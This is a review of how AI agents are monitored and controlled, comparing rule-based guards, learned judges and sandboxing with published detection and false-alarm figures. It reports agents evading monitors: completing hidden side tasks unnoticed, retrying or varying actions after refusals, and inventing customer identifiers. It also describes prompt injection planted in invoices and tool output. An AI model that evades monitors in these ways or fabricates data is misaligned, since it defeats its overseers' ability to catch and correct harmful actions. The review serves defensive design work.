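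A policy also needs a default for events that no rule mentions. The test policy allows them, which keeps the agent useful but means that a forgotten rule can let harmful actions through. If the policy blocked them instead, a forgotten rule would block harmless work, and people would probably notice it sooner.

### The record of past actions

Engineers can write the assistant's payment cap as a small state machine, a program that remembers a few values and updates them by fixed rules. Let C be the daily cap for one recipient, s the amount that the monitor has already admitted for that recipient today, and x the amount of the new transfer. The monitor checks whether

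s + x ≤ C

If so, it allows the transfer and adds x to s. Otherwise, it refuses the transfer and leaves s unchanged. At midnight, s resets to zero. With a cap of 500, three requests to pay the plumber would go as follows.

| Requested transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | Allow | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | Refuse | 450 |

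Splitting the last payment doesn't help the agent. A transfer of 50 would bring the total to exactly 500, and the monitor would refuse the next 50.

Even such a small program can go wrong. Suppose the total is 450 and two requests for 50 arrive together. If the monitor checks both requests before adding either to the total, both pass and the plumber gets 550. To prevent this, the monitor must check and update the total in a single step. It must also reject negative amounts, which would lower the total and allow more payments.

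Few of these designs could enforce the cap without changes. A check in AgentSpec receives the history of the current run, so a developer could add up the transfers in it, but the total would reset with each new run. The AEGIS gateway limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, but that limit applies to the number of calls rather than the amount of money. Sistla and colleagues leave counts and rate limits to future work.

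Tether records how sensitive each file is. In one example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not upload the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and then repeats the exact upload command. The monitor allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. The label would also follow the data through any number of intermediate files.

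According to Arunkumar and colleagues, CaMeL trusts the user's request, derives a plan from it, and runs that plan in a restricted interpreter that records where each value came from. When the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the invoice can supply the amount, but instructions planted in it can't add a second transfer to the plan. A rule could also require the account number to come from the user's address book rather than the invoice.

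*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL, unlike a sandbox, checks the origin of the data in each tool call. The paper criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a subset of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can go. It proposes a smaller, purpose-built language instead.

ConfGuard checks whether a value is physically plausible. Arunkumar and colleagues designed it for agents that schedule maintenance on industrial machines. A trained network estimates from sensor readings how many more operating cycles a machine will last, and the agent uses the estimate to decide how urgent a repair is. Tampered readings might make a failing machine look healthy. A monitor that checks only origins and permissions would miss this, because the data would come from an approved sensor and the agent would use an approved tool.

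The monitor's main rule is that a machine's remaining life never rises, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If a machine had about 70 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 60 now. An estimate of 120 or 20 would look suspicious, and the monitor sends the case to a person if the estimate is outside the permitted margin. The monitor compares each new estimate with the median of several recent accepted ones, so one bad estimate doesn't distort the comparison. A simpler version that only checked whether estimates fell within a fixed range missed attacks that made failing machines look healthy. After the agent chooses how urgent the repair is, a second check compares its choice with the one a fixed rule would make from the same readings.

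This monitor is not an assured guard by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, because it depends on a trained network's estimates. But Arunkumar and colleagues prove that even if the network is poor, the average false-alarm rate stays within a limit the operator sets, although attacks become harder to detect. The proof assumes that the machines used for calibration behave like those in service.

### Decisions and failures

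When an action breaks a rule, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a different action, or tell the model to reconsider. For example, one rule for self-driving cars increases the following distance when a vehicle is less than ten metres ahead. Telling the model to reconsider is the weakest response, because the next action again depends on the model's judgement.

Asking a person works for rare and important cases. The AEGIS gateway can hold a risky call for up to five minutes while a reviewer reads it and the agent waits. But Arunkumar and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't change a maintenance decision might still trigger enough alarms to stop the agent from doing useful work.

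Engineers also need to decide what happens when the monitor breaks, runs out of time or can't reach a decision. A monitor that refuses actions in these cases fails closed, and one that allows them fails open. As a precaution, Yuan and colleagues flag a call as suspicious when it contains too much text to scan completely.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) chose the opposite for the airline-booking agent in *Reason Less, Verify More*. If one of their checks crashes, the booking system still carries out the agent's request, so the crash doesn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment, but if the payment cap worked this way, anyone who could crash the check could remove the cap.

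### Attacks stopped, work lost and time added

Two error rates describe how well a monitor works. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it refuses. A monitor that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero, so neither rate means much without the other. The table gives the main results, but the tests differ too much to rank the monitors.

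| Monitor and test | Harm stopped | Harmless work lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec on a household robot, 250 risky tasks (Wang and colleagues) | All hazardous actions | Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 millisecond per check |
| AEGIS, 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls (Yuan and colleagues) | All 48 | 1.2% of calls refused | Median of 8.3 milliseconds per call |
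| Tether, 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless runs of coding agents (Sistla and colleagues) | All 344 | 4.7% of runs blocked | Tracing slowed the tests significantly |
| ConfGuard, 10,196 windows of engine data (Arunkumar and colleagues) | A hidden attacker's reach on healthy engines fell from 52.9% to 4.6% | 2.7% of clean windows sent to a person | Microseconds |

Progent and CaMeL were tested mainly against planted instructions. Arunkumar and colleagues note that both reportedly reduced successful attacks by a large amount in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, and that CaMeL solved 77% of the benchmark's tasks.

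The perfect scores need careful interpretation because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of the 250 risky household tasks. This is good evidence that a short rule can cover many cases once people know the danger, but it doesn't show much about how rules handle dangers that nobody listed.

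The researchers tested the monitor on a coding agent with 750 risky requests in 25 categories, and they report that it caught over 90% of unsafe cases. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The rules flagged none of the 58 cases in two categories, but the agent's code in those cases did not contain the fault that the request had asked for. Excluding them raises the figure to 91%. The researchers then examined the flagged code and allowed 58 of the 333 programs as harmless. The rules did badly on code that leaks information indirectly, flagging only 3 of 25 cases.

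Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some were too crude. One banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. A person reviewing the rule before installing it would probably have spotted the problem.

Tether's tests are closer to real work, because the agents did software tasks with ordinary shell commands. But Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which their system could follow every action. They estimate that in 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other, a monitor would have to understand the content. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so a company adopting the system should probably expect a rate of wrongful blocks above 4.7% at first.

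Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that weren't part of the task. A company might want to know about those changes. Tether blocked another 17 because it makes cautious assumptions about data. For example, if an agent's search of a whole folder opened confidential files, Tether treated the agent as having read them. For comparison, a language model that reviewed the same runs under its default settings caught 91.6% of the harmful ones and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones.

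These were replays of recorded runs, so the agents couldn't react to a refusal. The result shows how often the monitor would have stepped in, but not whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested their monitor with a working agent. Planted text changed the urgency of a repair 0% of the time, compared with 29% when the agent had only a defensive prompt. They explain that the zero follows from the design, because the monitor rejects any urgency that differs from its own calculation. Attacks through the sensors still succeeded 12% of the time, down from 54%. The monitor also does not stop planted text that changes other parts of a work order but leaves the urgency alone.

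Most of the delays are small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that Yuan and colleagues say a language model takes to respond. Tracing in the operating system is the exception, though Sistla and colleagues expect faster tools to reduce its delay.

### Does blocking help or hurt the agent's work?

Reddy and colleagues found that a monitor made an agent more successful, even though it could only take options away. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The booking system carries out any properly formed request, even one that the policy forbids, so an agent can wrongly cancel a ticket and get no error message. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final booking data were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

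They added four checks, called gates, that read the booking data before the agent could change anything. One gate blocked cancellations that the policy didn't allow. The others covered baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and attempts to change a record that the agent had not read. When a gate blocked a request, it returned the reason to the agent.

On 50 tasks with five attempts each, GPT-4o mini, a small older model from OpenAI, succeeded 29.6% of the time without the gates and 42.0% with them. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent with the gates, as its chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%.

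Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. It refused 161 requests across the experiments, none of which were part of the correct solution. In one task, the customer lied to obtain a cancellation. The agent with gates solved this task in all 16 attempts because the gate relied on the booking data, not the customer's story. Agents without gates solved it at most once in 16 attempts.

Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were correct. In a test with five gates, removing any gate except the cancellation gate improved the success rate. Each rule therefore needs its own test.

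The gain also depended on the tools. In a shop whose software already rejected forbidden requests, the gates were redundant. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the difference could be due to chance, and a coding error in the gates explained much of it. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. They wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the benefit on new tasks is less certain.

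*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports 2,970 tests in the airline and shop settings of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The "tax" is the extra conversation and computing that a safety check requires. The systems with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes.

But the check had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. The table compares an agent without a verifier to one whose verifier knew the safety rules. A safe success is a task completed without a violation.

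| Model and setting | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Success fell in only one of the four cases, and that drop is within the variation between runs, so these figures aren't evidence that blocking made the agents less successful. Safe success was very low with the verifier and no better without it. The two small models were bad at the tasks, and the verifier made them slower without making them much safer.

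The studies differ first in their checkers. Reddy and colleagues' gates were short programs that read the booking data and made no model calls. Sah and colleagues used the same language model that acted as the agent, with the safety rules in its prompt, so their verifier was a trained monitor rather than a rule-based one. It also came with a separate planning step, so some of the extra computing went to planning and not to checking.

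The studies also scored different kinds of violations. In the airline test with gates, a forbidden cancellation left the booking data wrong, so the task failed, and blocking the cancellation gave the agent another chance to succeed. Many of the violations that Sah and colleagues counted left the final data matching the benchmark's expected result. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent invented a name and postcode that the shop's system accepted. The benchmark scored the run as a success, so blocking that step would have made the agent safer but couldn't have raised its score.

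Sah and colleagues report that their verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden requests. This is hard to reconcile with their audit, which found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of runs by the same model in the same setting, counting runs with and without a verifier. Perhaps the verifier and the audit applied different standards. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, so it explains little of the result, but a monitor for real payments could hardly work that way.

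*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and calls the verifier tax the most consequential finding among them, but notes that it rests on one unreplicated study. The gain from gates was likewise measured on only one airline benchmark.

Sah and colleagues suggest a remedy that would let a rule-based monitor catch the most common violation they found. The monitor would record every customer and order number that the tools returned, and refuse any request containing a number not on the record. They have not tested this. It would probably stop the agent from using invented order numbers, but the agent would still have to ask the customer for the right one.

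## The case for monitors that use trained judgement

A rule can catch an invented order number because the monitor can look the number up, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement. Neighbours could identify "the woman in flat 12 who came in about her biopsy" from an email that contains no name, ID number or full address. A rule that searches for passport numbers would let that email through, and a rule broad enough to stop it would also stop much of the company's ordinary mail.

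People who favour learned monitors think many serious harms can't be recognised from the action alone. The same change to a program can be a repair or an act of sabotage, depending on what the program is for and what the user asked. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which introduces a commercial monitor for coding agents, gives the example of a command that installs a software package. The command may be what the task needs, or it may download malicious code, and only the context shows which.

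In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that it is doubtful anyone can write down the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They compare safety instructions to laws, which people often obey in letter but not in spirit when they have a reason to. As agents get better at planning, they find more of these loopholes, so small ambiguities matter more.

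On this view, a useful monitor has to interpret what it checks, which today requires a trained model. Even Sistla and colleagues, who build rule-based monitors, estimated that more than a fifth of their benchmark runs would need a monitor that can interpret content.

### From a watchdog to a "Scientist AI"

The idea predates today's agents. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) proposed a "watchdog AI" for machines that keep learning after their release. The watchdog would monitor the machine's inputs and outputs, assess the risk of each action in context, and shut the machine's output gate if an action fell outside acceptable bounds. It would not have to be smarter than the machine, because it would only have to reject unacceptable decisions, not find the best one. It could also present the machine with invented situations and record its responses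 while the gate kept them from taking effect.

Abbass and colleagues wanted the watchdog to be faster than the machine, to have its own perception, and to be both verifiable and adaptable. The last two requirements are in tension, so they asked for very slow, conservative adaptation. They also suggested using human-readable if-then rules for the decisions at the gate, with machine learning to update them. They did not test this design.

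In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) built a monitor, AgentMonitor, so that they could test AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, on the live internet without causing damage. Just before AutoGPT used the web or its files, AgentMonitor sent the task, the agent's previous response and other context to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and requested a safety score from 0 to 100. If the score was too low, the monitor stopped the test.

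Bengio and colleagues worry that a judge might have goals of its own, especially if developers build it from the same kind of model as the agent. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but would not pursue goals. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability exceeds what people will tolerate.

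The Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that could explain the evidence, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. It would not settle on one theory. It would weight each theory by how probable it is:

P(harm, given the action) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(harm, given the action and the theory)

Suppose the assistant is about to email a customer's tax file to an address it has never used. There is a 90% chance that the address belongs to the customer's accountant, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that a stranger planted it, in which case the chance of harm is 80%. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8%, so a company that tolerates a 1% risk would block the email. A judge that considered only the most likely explanation would put the risk at 0.1% and let the email through.

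A prediction can also influence what it predicts, as an election forecast might. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. They expect more computing power to bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas they think more training makes current systems more prone to deception.

This was a research plan, not a working monitor. If it succeeded, it would remove one reason to distrust a trained judge, that the judge might have a hidden preference for the agent to succeed. It would not remove Bloomfield and Rushby's reason, that nobody can show in advance where a large network will be wrong. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that people could ask the system to justify each step of an explanation.

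### How a model judge scores an action

Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, designed its monitor, Watcher Live, for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Fixed checks settle the obvious cases, such as commands that only read files. These cases make up 55% of actions in the company's own traffic. A cheap, fast language model reviews the rest and passes the doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model for the final decision.

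The models score each action's severity from 1 to 10 rather than returning "allow" or "block", and the monitor compares the score with a threshold that the customer can change. Apollo Research defines severity as the loss of control that an action would cause or reveal. The score depends on whether the user authorised the action, whom it affects, whether data would move somewhere less trusted, and whether anyone could reverse the result.

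| Severity | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | Running a program's tests as part of the task |
| 3 | Installing a common package that the task did not mention |
| 5 | Reading a file of passwords that the task does not need |
| 7 | Overwriting the history of a shared program that colleagues are working on |
| 9 | Sending money without clear permission |

Under this scale, a transfer of 200 to the plumber would be ordinary if the user had asked for it, but would score 9 if the assistant got the idea from a stranger's email. The daily cap would allow the transfer in both cases.

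The judge is also supposed to score a request by the harm likely to follow, not just by the act itself. For example, when an agent follows planted instructions and asks to open a password file, reading the file does no harm by itself, but the agent may leak the passwords in its next step.

Somebody still has to choose the threshold. On a severity scale, a lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones. Apollo Research tried different models and thresholds on its test data and chose a threshold of 6 for both models. Naihin and colleagues used a scale on which a high score means safe. They tried every threshold on 30% of their test runs and found that 68 gave the highest F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They point out that many users should not weigh those two shares equally.

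On the other 70% of the runs, AgentMonitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct. AutoGPT's own outputs included almost nothing dangerous, so the researchers wrote 57 bad outputs by hand, 30 unsafe and 27 merely off-task, and used them to replace 30% of nearly 2,000 real outputs. Each of the 57 had to appear about ten times, so most of them probably appeared in both the tuning data and the test data, which may have inflated the results.

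The high share of bad outputs also made the alarms look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use. The published figures imply that the monitor stopped about 9% of harmless outputs. That rate is tolerable when almost a third of all outputs are bad, but it would be unworkable for an agent that rarely does anything wrong.

### A trained score on top of fixed rules

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives the trained part of the monitor a smaller role. The monitor checks the agent's whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. The plan lists each tool call with its arguments, the permissions it needs and whether it can be undone. Nine fixed rules look for problems such as a missing permission or a privileged operation prompted by untrusted input. A separate scan looks for passwords and suspicious web addresses in the arguments. Each problem gets a severity, from low to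 critical.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to examples, then turns nine facts about the plan into a risk between 0 and 1. The facts include the plan's length, its cost and whether it deletes anything. Hossain and colleagues also calibrate the risk, so that about 70% of plans with a risk of 0.7 should be unsafe. The monitor takes the first decision in the following list that applies.

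| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block |
| One critical problem, risk of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical problem, risk below 0.75 | Ask the user |
| A high-severity problem | Ask the user |
| A medium-severity problem | Return the plan for revision |
| None of these, but risk of at least 0.70 | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Allow |

The trained score can change a block into a question to the user, or add a question where the rules found nothing serious. The score alone is not enough to approve a plan with a critical problem, so a bad score does limited damage, provided the user reads the question properly.

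On 128 synthetic plans, the hybrid and the rules alone both had an F1 score of 0.949 for detecting unsafe plans. But the hybrid chose the right response in 64% of cases, compared with 37% for the rules. Small differences on this benchmark deserve some caution, because Hossain and colleagues say it contains 428 plans but describe parts that add up to 491. On R-Judge, an outside benchmark of agent behaviour, the hybrid scored 0.861 and the rules 0.849, a difference well within the uncertainty.

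On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, both versions scored only 0.591. The benchmark's harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools and differ only in purpose, which nine facts about a plan's structure can't show. NEXUS takes only about 0.2 milliseconds per plan, but it doesn't read for meaning. It is therefore weak evidence for the main argument for learned monitors, which requires a judge that reads the content.

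### What developers have measured

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a monitor that relies on a model's judgement. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, looks for sabotage in employees' sessions with Claude Code. It covers at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It reads them after they have happened, so it can't block harmful actions, and the results show only how well a model can recognise them.

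The judge caught 91% of 187 synthetic runs containing subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of another 46 attacks, and all 5 real sessions that researchers had altered by hand. Anthropic calls this an early pilot evaluation and gives no false-alarm rate for it. In daily use, the judge raises about 10,000 alarms a week, and a second model removes common types of false alarm. Anthropic tested the judge without the second model, so the figures don't show how many attacks would still be flagged after both stages.

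Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a much less flattering result. It says that when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic's February report on its Claude Code monitoring does not contain these figures. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the report, expected Anthropic to replace the public version with one resembling a draft of 3 March, so the figures may come from there.

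Axios also writes that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. With these numbers, that can only mean that it caught 50% of attacks at least once in ten trials. It caught eight of these attacks in all ten trials and the other twelve in one to nine trials, so a single trial would catch between 23% and 47% of all attacks on average. A blocking monitor normally evaluates an action only once before deciding whether to block it.

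Apollo Research tested Watcher Live on 1,965 tool calls from 900 coding sessions. The company made the harmful examples by inserting failures of a chosen severity into real sessions. Language models supplied most of the severity labels, and the company checked the labelling method against more than 100 labels from a researcher. Watcher Live caught 92.9% of calls rated 8 to 10 for severity, including all those rated 9 or 10, and blocked none rated 1 to 3. It added 6–8% to the time the agent took and 3–5% to the cost.

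The company is describing its own product, and it chose the models, context and thresholds to do well on these tests. The headline figures also leave out severities 4 to 7, which include the threshold and probably the hardest cases. Even if all 1,965 calls had been harmless, blocking none of them would be compatible with a true false-block rate of about 0.15%.

| Monitor and test | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions stopped |
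|---|---|---|
| AgentMonitor, hand-written bad outputs | 98.3% | About 9%, from the published figures |
| Anthropic's judge, subtle synthetic attacks | 91% | Not given |
| Anthropic's monitoring, 40 attacks (Axios) | Half at least once in ten trials | Not given |
| Watcher Live, default version | 92.9% of severity 8–10 | None of severity 1–3 |
| Watcher Live, cheaper version | 88.4% of severity 8–10 | Under 1% of severity 1–3 |

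Given the gap between 91% and less than half, none of these figures should be quoted as the accuracy of learned monitors in general. The result depends heavily on who designed the attacks and how hard they tried.

### A million actions a day

Even a low false-block rate can produce many false alarms, because most actions are harmless. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor blocks 93% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones.

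True alarms: 10 × 0.93 = 9.3

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If the monitor blocks every action that raises an alarm, it blocks 10,000 harmless steps a day. If it sends them to people for review instead, the reviewers will have far too much to read and will probably start approving requests without looking.

The false-block rate must be far below 1% for such a monitor to be practical at this scale. Apollo Research reports that Watcher Live blocks fewer than one action in 1,000 in day-to-day traffic, which would mean at most 1,000 blocks a day here. Assuming the same 10 harmful actions, about one block in 100 would be correct.

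A second model can reduce the number of false alarms. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, the company would be left with about 100 false alarms and 8.8 true ones. But each additional filter can release a harmful action that the earlier model caught, so the missing test of Anthropic's second model matters.

### The limit on any judge

Lowering a monitor's miss rate usually raises its false-block rate. Ray proves that for every miss rate there is a lowest possible false-block rate, which depends on the information available to the monitor. Combining several judges or wrapping one in extra software can't push the false-block rate below this limit.

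A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a monitor can only sort emails into three groups.

| What the monitor finds | Share of harmful emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| A number that looks like a passport number | 60% | 1% |
| Other details that might be personal | 30% | 9% |
| Neither | 10% | 90% |

The best rule starts by blocking the group with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless emails. Blocking only emails with a passport-like number gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 1%. Also blocking the emails with other details lowers the miss rate to 10% and raises the false-block rate to 10%. The monitor can achieve rates in between by blocking a random share of a group. For example, if it blocks all the emails with a passport-like number and half of those with other details, the miss rate is 25% and the false-block rate is 5.5%. To get the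 miss rate below 10%, it must block some of the remaining emails, which include most of the harmless ones.

This ordering comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. Ray applies it to a single decision in which the monitor does not affect the evidence it receives.

Today's judges may still fall short of the theorem's limit, and a better model or prompt can make better use of the same email. Once a judge uses the email as well as possible, only new information can help, such as who the recipient is or where an instruction came from.

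Ray shows how much such information can matter. He presented each of 123 tool calls twice with the same instruction, which came from the user in the first version and from a tool's output, which might contain planted text, in the second. A judge that looked only at the action would give the second, unauthorised version the higher risk score half the time. Ray tested three models that had the information about the source, and only the largest could use it well. The model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored the unauthorised version as riskier 50% of the time, the one with 3 billion did so 56% of the time, and the one with 7 billion did so 97% of the time.

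### Twenty-three judges

Ray also compared 23 judges, including open models, closed models and purpose-built guard models. Each judge scored the same 132 short texts from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were the goals of planted instructions. The texts only described tasks and lacked the context that a judge of real tool calls would have.

Given one ordinary task and one attack, the 23 judges gave the attack the higher risk score 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better, and no judge was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google that scored 81%. The test was too small to detect modest differences, so it doesn't show that the judges were equally good.

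Ray then tried to choose thresholds that would guarantee a maximum miss rate. With a limit of 5%, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks. With a limit of 20%, it missed about 14% of attacks, but the uncertainty range reached 26%.

The 5% result probably reflects the small sample more than any weakness in model judges. The method treats the next harmful action as a possible miss, so with n harmful examples it can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Ray split the 35 attacks in half, which left 17 or 18 for setting the threshold. Even a judge that caught all 18 could have guaranteed a miss rate no lower than about 5.3%. A company that wants a limit of 0.1% would need at least 999 harmful examples, and they would have to resemble the harmful actions its agents will attempt. Few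 companies have that many, and an attacker has good reason to try actions the examples don't cover.

### What the agent does after a refusal

A miss rate of 5% sounds low, but an agent may try more than once. If it makes 20 harmful attempts and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent that keeps trying has a 64% chance of success against a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions. Halting the agent after three refusals would reduce this to about 14%. But if the monitor also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, it would block about ten actions in a harmless task of 1,000, so the same limit would probably halt that task too.

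The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the agent repeats essentially the same attempt and the judge always gives it the same score, the chance stays at 5% even after 20 attempts. If the agent varies its attempts until it finds a type that the judge misses, the chance could be much higher than 64%. Among the 40 attacks that Axios describes, the monitoring caught some every time and others never, which suggests that the type of attack matters a lot.

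Blocking also affects what the agent tries next. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically when nothing stops them. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings of their unblocked behaviour, like those used to test Tether, could not distinguish them.

Ray therefore ran a small agent on AgentDojo with and without a judge, 949 times in each condition. Without a judge, planted instructions succeeded in 45 runs (4.7%). A judge with 3 billion parameters reduced this to 4 runs (0.4%), but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A judge with 7 billion parameters blocked only 12% of calls and hardly affected the agent's work, but planted instructions still succeeded in 30 runs (3.2%), a reduction that could be due to chance.

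In another 389 paired runs, the stricter judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was present. The more lenient judge prevented 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only when it was present. Ray concludes that refusals led the agent to take courses of action it would not otherwise have taken, some of them harmful.

Ray also derives when a monitor should block if it takes these effects into account. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, λ the cost of the harm, and w the cost of blocking a harmless action. Let Γ be how much worse the future is expected to be after a refusal than after permission. The monitor should block if

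λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Suppose p is 0.1, λ is 100 and w is 5. The left side is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. If a refusal has no later effects, Γ is zero and the monitor should block. But if a refusal would push the agent into a workaround with an expected loss of 8, a refusal alone makes things worse, and halting the agent would be better.

A monitor can estimate Γ only if it remembers what it has refused. In a simple two-step model that Ray solved exactly, a monitor with a full memory met the same safety target as one with a fixed threshold, at about half the cost.

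### Shared blind spots

The most obvious objection to using one language model to check another is that both may make the same mistakes, because developers train the two on similar text with similar methods. Anthropic's judge for Claude Opus 4.6 was that model's immediate predecessor, and the verifier that Sah and colleagues tested was the same model as the agent.

There is some evidence that monitors miss things their own developer's agents do. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed suspicious side tasks unnoticed in 18% of attempts on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that tests agents against automated monitors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic found problems with these experiments and thinks the true figure is probably lower. The result also doesn't show whether the shared developer was the cause, because a monitor from another company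 might have missed the same tasks.

A judge might also detect harm and still let it pass. Anthropic ran a few small tests of whether a model would let bad behaviour by another copy of itself pass, and saw nothing concerning. METR is not very reassured, because it expects models can detect that such scenarios are artificial.

Supporters of learned monitors can reply that the judge doesn't have to be related to the agent's model. Watcher Live by default uses an OpenAI model for the cheap first stage and an Anthropic model for the final decision, and customers can substitute others. How the models are combined matters as much as who made them. Watcher Live blocks a call that reaches its models only if both flag it, so the second model reduces false alarms but can't reduce misses and may add to them.

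To reduce misses, the monitor would have to block any action that either model flags. Assume that each model misses 5% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The pair would then miss 0.25% of harmful actions if the models' errors were independent, but 5% if their errors were identical. The monitor would wrongly block between 1% and 2% of harmless actions. Developers can't calculate the pair's true miss rate from the models' separate scores, so they have to test the two together.

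Another reply is to give the judge less to read. A judge that sees only the recipient, the amount and the user's original request can't be misled by the agent's explanation or by text planted in the invoice. But this removes useful evidence. Apollo Research found that its judges nearly always did better with more of the session. Leaving out the results of tool calls made the judges slightly worse but saved a lot of money, while leaving out the agent's messages made them worse. Naihin and colleagues likewise found that their monitor raised more false alarms when it couldn't see the agent's previous response. For the rule on personal data, the judge has to read the email itself, but it may not need the web pages the assistant read before writing it.

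The strongest reply is to keep fixed rules underneath the judge, as NEXUS does, and let the judge make them stricter but never looser. Even if the assistant's judge were wrong about every invoice in a day, the plumber would still receive no more than 500. Personal data is harder to protect this way, because an assistant that has to write to new customers can't work under the strict rule against unapproved addresses.

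## The case for isolation first

A monitor only has to judge whether an email leaks a passport number if the assistant has access to both the number and email. People who put isolation first would start by removing as much of that access as the job allows, because nobody has to write a rule about something the agent can't reach or trust a model to judge how the agent uses it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends limiting the agent's surroundings first and steering the model's behaviour second, because supervision misses things. Claude Code used to ask the user before each risky step. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. A trained classifier can now make many of these decisions. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

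A limit on access has no such miss rate as long as the sandbox works. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, whatever a careless user or an attacker tells it to do. Limiting access also guards against harms that nobody foresaw. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Removing the network connection blocks every route that needs one, including those that the writers of a list of forbidden actions might miss.

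In practice, isolation mostly consists of three measures, the first of which is to give the agent a separate machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can reach only the folders the user has selected.

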